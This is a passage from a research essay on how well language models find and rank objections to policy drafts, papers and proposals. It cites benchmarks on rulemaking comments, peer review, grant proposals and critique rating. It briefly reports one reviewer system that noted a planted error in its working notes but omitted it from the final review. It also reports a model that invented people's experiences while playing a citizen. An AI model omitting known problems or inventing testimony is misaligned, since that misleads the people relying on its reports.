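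*ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 of these damaged papers and counted how often a review mentioned the planted error. Its own system caught 27% of the errors, and three rival systems running on a much larger model caught 15% to 21%. *ProReviewer*'s system sometimes recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. All of these systems used Qwen models, and stronger models may do better.

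Other results favour the models. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic reviewers with human ones on 600 machine-learning papers. One system found 64% of critical flaws, against 31% for the humans, although no system matched the humans on every measure. However, the list of flaws used for scoring included only those that a human or automatic reviewer had raised and a model had then confirmed. The comparison therefore left out flaws that every reviewer missed, which are the kind that worry the sceptics.

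These detection rates show how much reassurance a critic's list of objections should give. Suppose a plan has a fatal flaw with probability *q*, and a critic catches such a flaw with probability *d* and never reports one that isn't there. If the critic reports no fatal flaw, the probability that the plan has one is *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*), however many minor objections the critic lists. If *q* is 50%, a critic that catches 27% of fatal flaws lowers the probability only to about 42%, and one that catches 64% lowers it to about 26%.

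People find it hard to judge what a list omits. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main causes and a category for all other problems. When the researchers removed three causes, the share of failures that students assigned to "other" should have risen sixfold, from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics did almost as badly. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little. An expert author may therefore be somewhat protected against a model's omissions.

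Messeri and Crockett describe a similar "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI tools can test for all the testable hypotheses. Long critiques may mislead readers further, since *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations from a model raised people's confidence in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

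Several experiments have also found that AI help can raise confidence while performance falls:

- In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, with 812 participants, access to a model raised average confidence in the film answers from 29.6 to 75.9 points when no money was at stake. The share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Participants could decline to answer, but with the model available they did so only 1% of the time, compared with 17% without it. The researchers had chosen questions that the model would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy says nothing about its usual quality.
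- Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and improved.
- Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared ways of using a model for study among 85 participants. A standard chatbot left people feeling that they understood the material well, yet they had learned the least.

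None of these experiments tests the prediction directly. An answer from a model gives its user a reason to feel confident, but a list of 20 objections might make the user less confident. Slovic and colleagues note that just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely. An author might therefore worry too much about the listed problems and still neglect one that the list omits. To test this directly, researchers could plant a serious flaw in a plan, give some authors a list of objections that omits it, and measure both their confidence and whether they find the flaw.

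Safety documents can give false assurance. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the findings of Haddon-Cave's inquiry. The manufacturers had produced a long safety case, a document arguing that the aircraft was safe, but 40% of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and would rename them "risk cases" to keep attention on danger. People wrote the Nimrod documents without language models, which make such paperwork much easier to produce.

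*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes a related problem from Denzel's work as a military planner at US Forces Japan. Models produced orderly, balanced plans that hid which choices nobody had made. His team got more from the models by generating several competing descriptions of the command's role and looking for the point at which each broke down.

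The form of the questions may also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people examine a model's plan for a piece of writing. Asking people to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance, while asking "what if" did not, even though it felt more helpful. For the A–B agreement, examining assumptions would mean asking, before reading any list of objections, how each state will learn where the other keeps its chips.

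### The questions in dispute

Supporters and sceptics disagree on these points, most of which researchers can test:

1. Do models raise the objections that experts and affected people raise, or mainly the familiar ones?
2. Can a model tell a strong objection from a weak one, or must a person sort the list?
3. Does telling models to disagree produce new objections, or the same ones in different voices?
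4. Do models soften their criticism when the author of the plan is asking?
5. Do simulated leaders behave like real ones in a crisis? If not, does the difference come from the training text, the model or the design of the game?
6. Can simulated governments and companies show how real ones would respond to an AI treaty or a race to build AI?
7. Do policies that work in simulated negotiations and shared-resource games also work with people?
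8. Can past policies provide a fair test of a model critic, when the model may already have read how they turned out?
9. Do authors who rely on the same models end up with similar plans and the same blind spots?

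## Do models raise the objections that experts and the public raise?

Before a US federal agency issues a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and invite comments from anyone. It must answer the significant comments before it finishes the rule. This process, called notice and comment, leaves a written record of who objected to what, so researchers can compare a model's objections with people's. *DOCKET* gathers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and uses some of them to test five language models.

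The main result is that, without personas, 70% to 82% of the models' claims matched nothing a real commenter had said. Whether this means the models failed as critics depends on the matching method and the quality of the unmatched objections.

### Turning comments into a score

Comments range from a single line to a long legal brief, so the researchers first broke the drafts and comments into comparable pieces. One model extracted each draft's provisions (its individual obligations, permissions, prohibitions, conditions and exceptions). Another split each comment into claims, short statements that each make one point. An American Civil Liberties Union comment on a Department of Homeland Security privacy rule, for example, yielded five claims, including that an exemption could prevent people from seeing or correcting their own records. Campaigns can send tens of thousands of nearly identical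 comments, so the software grouped these and counted each group once.

A chain of models then linked claims to the provisions they addressed. At first, the model that made the final decision often treated two texts as unrelated when they took opposite sides of the same question. After its instructions were changed to count such pairs as related, its agreement with a hand-checked set of matches rose from 67% to 96%.

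The benchmark, DOCKETBench, covers the 558 rulemakings that had between 5 and 100 provisions and at least three claims about them. Together they contain 43,371 distinct human claims. The models tested were gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5 from OpenAI, and Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. Each model received summaries of a draft's provisions and wrote a list of claims about them.

Some runs added to this basic prompt. In the persona runs, a model answered seven times, as a company, a labour union, an advocacy group, an expert body, a state or local government, a law firm and an ordinary citizen, and the researchers pooled the answers. In other runs, gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini received two real comments as examples, received facts from comments on other rules, or could search for such facts.

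To score a run, the researchers paired each of the model's claims with the three most similar human claims about the same rule. Then gpt-4o-mini labelled each pair as the same, related, different or opposing, and only "same" counted as a match. In a blind check of 52 pairs, a person agreed with 86.5% of the labels.

Precision is the share of the model's claims that some commenter also made, and recall is the share of the commenters' claims that the model also made. Suppose commenters make ten distinct claims about a rule on reporting data centres, and a model writes 20. If four of the model's claims match and together cover three of the human claims, precision is 4/20, or 20%, and recall is 3/10, or 30%. If the model instead wrote 60 claims of the same quality, 12 would match, and these might cover six of the ten human claims. Precision would still be 20%, but recall would double to 60%.

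### What the models wrote

The benchmark's results with personas look much like the second half of that example. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Precision with personas | Recall with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 20.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 53.8 |
| gpt-5-mini | 19.6 | 40.4 | 19.8 | 58.7 |
| gpt-5 | 18.1 | 37.8 | 20.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 33.3 | 32.5 | 45.6 |

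Personas raised recall by 12 to 27 points and barely changed precision. For most models, recall rose mainly because the persona runs produced three to six times as many claims. The scoring method also favours long lists. A typical gpt-5-mini run without personas has about 47 claims, and if each is compared with three human claims, the run can match at most 141. A quarter of the rules had 220 or more human claims. Llama-3.3-70B is an exception. Its persona runs produced only about half as many claims as its basic run, but recall still rose by 12 points, so the roles seem to have added some variety.

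Having a model write in a group's voice did little to help it find that group's real arguments. The resulting claims matched the group's comments only 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as expected by chance, and they matched other groups' comments almost as well. Providing facts from earlier comments helped more, raising gpt-5's precision from 18.1% to 24.7%, though its recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6%.

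The models' claims were also spread much more evenly across a draft than people's were. They covered 78% to 99% of its provisions, compared with 46% for all the human commenters together. People mostly wrote about a few provisions, presumably the ones that would affect them.

For gpt-5-mini without personas, the researchers also compared what each claim asked for and what kind of argument it made.

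| Share of claims (%) | gpt-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a change to the draft | 85.9 | 43.8 |
| Oppose it outright | 5.1 | 30.4 |
| Support it | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| Argue from procedure | 60.3 | 15.7 |
| Argue from economics | 5.1 | 13.6 |
| Argue from moral or social values | 4.5 | 26.6 |
| Argue from experience | 0.8 | 5.8 |

A typical procedural claim is that a provision is unclear or lacks details about implementation. These severalfold differences are the benchmark's best evidence that a model's objections will differ in kind from the public's. But they come from one model, and the prompt may explain some of them. It called for "a concrete point about a specific provision", which does little to elicit objections to the rule as a whole.

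The models' comments resembled human comments much more closely in form. When the researchers had the models write full comments, 72% to 82% of their lines of argument and 65% to 80% of their stylistic habits also appeared in human comments on the same rule. This resemblance can mislead. Playing a citizen in a rulemaking on renewable fuel, gpt-5-mini wrote, "I saw friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town." The model invented these people, so a drafter can't learn from the sentence how the rule affects anyone.

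### Which groups the models agree with

*DOCKET* also reports that most of the models agree with government and industry more than with labour unions. The agreement rate is the share of pairs that agree rather than oppose each other, counting only pairs in which a model and a commenter make a point about the same thing. For example, gpt-4o-mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38%. The gap was much smaller for gpt-5, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61% (margin of error 53% to 71%).

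This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because human claims also agree with unions less often than with other groups. When the researchers compared human claims about one rule with comments on other rules from the same agency, the claims agreed with unions 14% of the time and with every other group 23% to 36% of the time. The paper's appendix concludes from this that the models are no more opposed to labour than other commenters are, although its main text says they are more opposed. Three-quarters of the unions' claims concern safety, and the models often argued against the unions' position on that subject.

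The models also did not overlook unions' claims more than other groups' claims. After the researchers corrected a badly wrong earlier estimate, each group's share of the matched claims was within about 4% of what its share of the comments would predict. The skew is therefore mostly in the position a model takes on a point, and much less in whose points it covers. For 18% of the human claims that a model addressed directly, it argued both for and against the claim in the same run.

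### What an unmatched objection is worth

An objection that no commenter made could be a discovery, but it could also be wrong or too minor for anyone to have sent in. DOCKETBench can't distinguish these cases, and between 55% and 63% of the models' claims made a point that no commenter had made, on a subject that commenters had raised. GiveWell discarded about 85% of its model's objections, but that figure isn't comparable because its staff read the objections first.

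Matching a public comment doesn't prove that an objection is good either. Agencies disagreed with 35% of the comments they answered, and the researchers don't claim that the commenters were right. Recall among the comments that changed a rule would be more useful, and the dataset should allow someone to calculate it. In one case, the Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when crews had loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. A commenter suggested that passengers needed a warning when a wheelchair had not been loaded. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether their wheelchair is on board.

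The test also put the models at a disadvantage. The prompt asked what comments the public was likely to submit, although the paper sums up the task as asking how a rule should change. A model that found a flaw too obscure for the public to notice therefore had reason to leave it out. The models were given summaries of the provisions but not the agency's reasons for them, and many real commenters attack those reasons. The newest model tested, gpt-5, is more than a year old and ran at a low reasoning setting.

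No human commenter was scored in the same way, so it is hard to say whether 20% precision is low. Research on scientific peer review includes both a human comparison and expert judgements of the models' unmatched objections.

### Comparisons with human peer reviewers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the papers' supplementary files and code, search the web, and raise up to five points each. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the evidence supported it.

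About 26% of the models' criticisms did not appear in any human review. Of these, 82% were correct, compared with 84% of the criticisms that a human had also made. Among the correct criticisms, 58% of those made only by models were highly significant, compared with 64% of those that a human had also made.

Human reviewers also overlapped little with one another. On average, one reviewer raised only 26% of the points that another had raised about the same paper, and a single model raised 27% of them. A critic who misses most of an expert's points may therefore be no worse than a second expert. Together, the three models commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that people criticised, but made only 46% of the criticisms people made. There was a similar gap in rulemaking, where models covered nearly every provision but missed most of the claims.

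The unmatched claims in rulemaking may be correct less often than the 82% found in peer review, because a limit of five points makes a model choose its best ones, while DOCKETBench asked for as many claims as real commenters would submit. The peer-review figures are also inexact, because an AI judge decided which criticisms were the same. It wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs that differed, when only about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers truly matched. After the researchers corrected for these errors, the estimated share of the models' criticisms that no human made ranged from 16% to 35%. The scientists could presumably also tell which criticisms came from models, because those followed a fixed format.

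The most common complaint about the models was that they lacked knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that they are kept inside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to release them. The models also wrongly listed things as missing, such as a correction procedure that one paper described in full. But they did read the authors' code, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long.

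Newer models have not clearly closed the gap in coverage. Kim and colleagues used their data to build an automatic test that measures how many of the strongest human criticisms a model also makes. Claude Opus 4.5 made 38% of them and Opus 4.7 made 39%, while GPT-5.2 made 32% and GPT-5.4 made 27%. Part of the gap comes from the test's limit of five criticisms. When GPT-5.4 could raise up to 15, its share rose to 42%, and an AI judge still rated about 95% of its criticisms as correct, significant and well supported. A drafter should probably ask for more than five objections.

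A much larger trial, at the major AI conference AAAI-26, relied on opinions. The organisers gave each of 22,977 papers a labelled AI review alongside the human ones, for less than a dollar per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the human reviewers and the senior committee members who oversaw them. In 47% of responses, they agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch. In 49%, they agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% of responses said that it had changed the respondent's assessment of the paper. The survey was voluntary and respondents knew which review was the AI's, so their answers reflect the reputation of these reviews as well as their content.

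### Planted flaws in grant proposals

Researchers can deliberately add flaws to a document, as Dycke and Gurevych did with AI papers, so that they don't have to rely on what human reviewers happened to say. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, applied this method to six proposals submitted to a British research funder. Grant proposals resemble governance plans more than finished papers do, because reviewers must decide whether something will work before anyone has tried it. The team devised 42 flaws, such as inflated budgets, missing staff and impossible timetables, and had a model review the flawed versions.

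The model detected 21% of the flaws. It did best when it reviewed the proposal in separate parts, averaging 0.29 out of 1, compared with 0.17 when it read everything at once. A council of five personas, including a cost analyst and a "methodological sceptic", also scored 0.17 despite using far more computation.

The model's detection score varied by type of flaw, from 0.06 for unclear writing to 0.41 for mismatches between a proposal and the funder's call. The model never objected when the researchers removed the explanations of acronyms. The researchers suggest that models fill such gaps from context so routinely that they don't report them.

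That is surprising given the rulemaking results, in which gpt-5-mini constantly raised objections about procedure and lack of clarity. One explanation is that models tend to call passages vague whether or not they are. Nobody has tested this, and the two studies used different models and documents. If it is true, a drafter should ask the model for the exact words that are unclear and two readings of them that would lead to different results.

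The 21% figure probably understates what the best models can do. Proposals are confidential, so the team used GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that can run on the university's own machines. All six proposals came from one computer science department, and some of the flaws were artificial. The team didn't ask human reviewers to look for the same flaws, so the 21% can't be compared with a human detection rate. The advice to review a document in parts is more likely to apply to governance proposals, at least to long bills. It would matter less for the A–B agreement, which has only four promises.

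### Recommendations on Chinese social security

Models might do better at proposing policies than at criticising them. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) took ten papers from a Chinese journal on social security, removed the policy recommendations, and had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o write new ones from the rest of each paper. Three experts then ranked the new and original recommendations without knowing which was which. DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers, the human researchers came second overall, and GPT-4o came last on nine.

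The experts liked DeepSeek-R1's detail. On insurance for delivery riders, for example, the human researchers had recommended flexible payments that suit irregular incomes. DeepSeek-R1 proposed that workers who earn less than 60% of the local average wage pay pension contributions on a base of 40% to 50%, and cited a German scheme for low-paid jobs.

The model was weaker than the human researchers on cost, risk and resistance to a policy. Its plan for the riders would have required platforms to pay contributions automatically and fined those that evaded them. It judged that costs were controllable and that resistance would be low. A model that judges its own proposals this way might also fail to warn a drafter about who will oppose a plan, though that would need a separate test.

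The ranking is less certain than nine wins out of ten makes it look. To hide which recommendations came from people, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the human paragraphs into bullet points, and other experts checked that the bullet points kept the meaning. Condensing could still have removed reasons and qualifications that made the human versions persuasive. The models are also old, and because the study is about recommendations, it offers only indirect evidence about objections.

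### What a critic of the A–B agreement would probably miss

A model that reviewed the A–B agreement would probably comment on all four promises. It would ask how the states will measure computation, what makes a data centre "large" and what inspectors may look at. It could well raise the problem of undeclared sites. Several other kinds of objection seem less likely to appear:

- **A should not sign at all.** Perhaps A's companies would obey the cap because journalists and courts watch them, while B's would not. No change of wording answers that, and gpt-5-mini opposed drafts outright about a sixth as often as people did.
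- **The cap is unfair.** It might preserve the lead of whichever state has the better models today, or impose costs on countries that had no say.
- **The inspections won't work in practice.** A data-centre manager might know that 30 days is enough time to move the relevant equipment. A former weapons inspector might know how hosts delay a visit without formally refusing it.
- **Someone in B will block it.** The agreement depends on a ministry or a company opening its buildings to foreigners, and the drafters may not know which one has the power to refuse.

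Drafters can ask for some of these directly, for example by telling the model to argue that A should refuse to sign. This is less likely to work for practical experience. Drafters need to talk to a weapons inspector for that, because a model can invent an inspector's memories as easily as it invented the cousins who left town.

Rulemaking is an imperfect comparison for treaties, which have no public comment period and whose most important critics may be officials who never publish their views. The benchmark also counts only human claims that address an existing provision, so it provides little evidence on whether models raise objections to what a draft leaves out, such as a right to visit a suspected site.

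### A test on AI governance drafts

To settle the question, a study would collect objections to real AI governance drafts, such as bills, treaty texts and company safety policies, before anyone had published criticism of them. Current models and a group of people, including lawyers, engineers, former officials and those the plan would affect, would receive each draft with the same instruction to find faults. An editor would rewrite all the objections in one style, and experts who did not know the source would judge whether each was true, important and specific enough to act on. The drafters would say which objections were new to them.

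The study should also measure how much human critics' objections overlap with each other, since otherwise a low score for a model means little. Planting a few serious flaws in some of the drafts would show what people and models both miss. Some participants should work from a model's list of objections, because the practical choice is often between an expert alone and an expert with a model.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose one critic raises 40% of the serious objections and another raises 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 400 serious objections, or 20 from each of 20 drafts. They would need more if a critic who catches one objection to a draft is more likely to catch the others. If a thorough human review takes about 50 working days, as it does at GiveWell, reviewing 20 drafts would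 take about 1,000 days of expert time, so a first study would probably have to use shorter drafts or detect only larger differences.

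## Can models tell a strong objection from a weak one?

A model can write 50 objections to a draft in a few minutes, but a person needs hours to work out which ones matter. GiveWell's staff did this sorting by hand and discarded about 85% of what they read. Model critics would be far more useful if models could do the sorting too. But a model that sorted badly would do harm, because the author would never see the strong objections it discarded.

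### Rating critiques of arguments

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics, politics and similar subjects, and rated them by hand. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Most of the underlying questions have no agreed answer, but the researchers expected people to agree more readily on whether an objection is good than on who is right. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales:

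- **Centrality:** how badly the argument fails if the claims under attack are false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** whether a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism.
- **Overall:** how good the critique is, taking centrality multiplied by strength as the starting point.

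(Another scale records whether the critique sticks to a single issue.)

One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 1.0 for centrality, but no more than 0.1 for strength and 0.05 overall. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it whether or not Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. This critique scored between 0.95 and 1.0 overall.

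Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique an overall score of 0.9 and compared it to the "devastating" critiques that philosophical arguments sometimes face. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning.

Some of the scoring rules suit governance plans well. A critique that says only that a policy "could have other downsides" should get zero for strength, because anyone who proposes a policy already knows that. "B might cheat" would get zero for the same reason. A critique that finds a loophole in a proposed method still scores high when the loophole is easy to fix, so the objection about undeclared data centres should do well. But when an argument is ambiguous, raters mostly assume the plausible reading that most weakens the critique. This rule works poorly for a treaty, because B will choose whichever reading suits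 it.

### Measuring a model's ranking

To score a model, the researchers compare its overall ratings with an expert's. Their main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, looks at every pair of critiques of the same argument:

*E* = (1/*N*) × Σ *m*ᵢⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ|

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the expert's ratings of the two critiques. The multiplier *m*ᵢⱼ is 0 if the model puts the pair in the same order as the expert, 1 if it reverses the order and ½ if it rates them equally. Ranking a worthless critique above an excellent one therefore raises *E* much more than reversing two critiques with similar ratings. The final score is the average of *E* over all the arguments.

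Suppose an expert and a model rate three objections to the A–B agreement (the ratings are invented):

| Objection | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors cannot visit undeclared centres | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B can split a training run into stages | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The draft does not name the language of reports | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model reverses the top two, which adds a penalty of 0.3, and orders the other two pairs correctly. Its error is 0.3/3, or 0.10. A complete reversal would give an error of (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.53, and random guessing would average half of that.

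On the real dataset, GPT-5, the best model tested, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get half of the weighted comparisons wrong, so GPT-5 got roughly 23% wrong. A human rater did better than GPT-5 on a different measure, which compares the ratings themselves instead of their order. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

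Models have improved since then. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from August 2026, reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 when the model reasoned in writing before rating, and 0.065 when it answered immediately. Qwen 3.6-27B, a much weaker judge, had errors of 0.100 and 0.108. These figures come from a small evaluation, so a comparison with GPT-5's 0.080 is only approximate.

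### Worthless critiques with high scores

The follow-up also examined critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. In one test set, Qwen gave at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models (about 17 of 58) but to only 10% of those written by people (about 4 of 42). Qwen may have taken fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality.

The way critiques were selected for the dataset may exaggerate the gap. Cooper and colleagues had models generate a large number of critiques and had their best model judges rate them. They then picked many critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Suppose models write 1,000 worthless critiques and a judge overrates 50 of them. If the researchers add 30 of those 50 and 30 of the other 950 to the dataset, the judge will seem to overrate half of all worthless model-written critiques, when it actually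 overrates 5%. The real selection was much milder, and the follow-up calls it fairly weak because nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

The selection effect is a flaw in the comparison between human and model writing, but it would also occur in practice. If a drafter asks a model for the best 15 of its 50 objections, the drafter gets the ones the model rates highly, including any it overrates.

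As a rough illustration, suppose 15 of 100 objections are worth pursuing, and a model gives high scores to 12 of those and to 29% of the other 85. An author who reads only the high-scoring objections reads about 37, of which a third are good. If the model gives high scores to only 10% of the bad ones, the author reads about 20, and more than half are good. In both cases the author skips most of the objections but misses three good ones.

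The team trained Qwen to give a single digit close to the expert's rating, then tested it on critiques it had not seen. Training reduced the ranking error in all five divisions of the data they tried, closing about half the gap with Opus. On the test set with the worthless critiques, the trained model gave none of them 0.9 or more. A judge could achieve that by never giving high scores, but this would not improve its ranking. In one of the five divisions, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training reduced it to 0.053.

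The gains also persisted when the team had the critiques reworded, so the model had not simply memorised the original wording. It could still be relying on cues that rewording preserves, perhaps including length. Cooper and colleagues admit that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

A few hundred ratings were enough for this improvement, and a large think tank could collect that many. At 5 to 15 minutes per rating, 300 ratings would take 25 to 75 hours.

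### Choosing between research proposals

Results are much worse when models have to judge research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

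The benchmark includes only clear preferences, where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues drew scores for the same proposals from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. Those scores were higher for the proposal the first researcher preferred 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%.

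With 92 independent pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. These results don't support a ranking of the models, but they suggest that general progress has brought little improvement on this task.

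The 77% agreement among humans comes from people who had each discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models worked alone. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Even among confident preferences with a two-point gap, between proposals for different questions, Baig and colleagues found 59% agreement before discussion and 79% after. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores did not raise agreement, so the conversation itself seems to have helped. A drafting team that sorts objections by hand should probably do so in pairs.

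The models were told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but they often based their choice on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs written for different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Drafters can guard against this mistake by hiding the question, which raised the second figure to 47%. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, so drafters who have a model rank objections should run it several times with the list in a different order.

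### Models and experts disagree about novelty

A good objection also has to be new, and models seem to be poor judges of that. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions behind published computer science papers with questions that GPT-5.5 proposed after reading the same background papers. Two experts and two models judged which question in each of 50 pairs was less obvious. The experts did not know where the questions came from.

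| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question (%) | Preferred the published paper's question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14 | 78 |
| Expert 2 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 18 |

The remaining judgements were ties. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of pairs, but agreed with the models on only 22% to 40%. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions looked like gaps in the literature but were small variations on one of the background papers.

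The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.5, because the published questions came from highly cited papers and a model had reconstructed them from the finished work. That doesn't explain why the model judges preferred GPT-5.5's questions. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges directly how closely each question stuck to one source, the judges did identify the problem. On a scale from 0 to 3, Gemini's scores averaged 0.47 for the published questions and between 1.00 and 1.55 for the various models' questions. A drafter may therefore do better to ask "Is this just a small change to something in the draft?" than "Is this new?"

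*TASTE* contains a similar finding. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models' novelty judgments apparently reflected something that mattered to the researchers but had little effect on which proposals the models preferred. A model wrote all the proposals in *TASTE*, so a bias toward model-written text could not have skewed the comparisons the way it might have with the research questions.

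Neither study measures whether a critique is new to a particular team. Cooper and colleagues tell raters to ignore whether they had already thought of a critique. That is sensible for a dataset, but a drafter most wants to know whether a critique is new to their team. A model can't judge this either unless the team gives it a record of what they have considered.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

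Models seem fairly good at rating critiques but nearly useless at choosing proposals. This is probably partly because a judge can check a critique against the argument in front of it, while the value of a research proposal depends on how the research will turn out. In the discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded, different expectations about how research would turn out caused 23% of the disagreements, weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently caused another 21%, and misreading caused 17%.

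The material also differs. The rated critiques range from careful human refutations to model-written nonsense, and the two often look different on the page. The *TASTE* proposals all came from one model, which also graded them and discarded most of those it graded lower. That filtering may have removed many of the differences a model can detect. If so, *TASTE* understates how well models would sort an unfiltered list, while the critique dataset probably overstates it.

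Both benchmarks also rest on a few people's opinions. Cooper rated almost every critique in the dataset, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels in *TASTE*. The case for trusting such ratings is that after six raters spent seven or eight hours discussing a sample of 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained. The raters could agree on how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about its conclusion.

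But one of the three concerned a policy, and governance plans are likely to provoke the same dispute. The argument was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They differed over whether anyone who proposed such a policy would already have taken the objection into account. When experts disagree like this, a model that matches one expert's ratings has learned that expert's view, and the drafters may need to hear from someone else.

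Where results exist, they would be a better standard than opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate program wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts, which used 2.3 times as much computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This shows that a model's poor agreement with experts on proposals need not mean poor research judgement in general. It doesn't show that the *TASTE* researchers were wrong, because Opus could learn from each experiment before designing the next.

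Nobody can run the A–B agreement several times to see which objections come true. Drafters could still split the work of sorting objections between models and people, according to what each objection depends on. A model can reasonably discard the claim that the draft has no exit clause, because the text shows whether it has one, and someone can check a sample of the model's rejections in a few minutes. Whether B's security ministry would turn inspectors away depends on facts outside the text and on how officials weigh them. On present evidence, a person who knows B should decide how seriously to take that objection.

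## Does asking models to disagree produce real disagreement?

Drafters who find a model's objections too mild or too similar can tell it to disagree, either with the plan or with other models. The Catholic Church gave people a similar instruction in 1587, when it began using a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Psychologists have since tested whether an assigned opponent helps as much as someone who really disagrees.

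### Assigned and sincere dissenters

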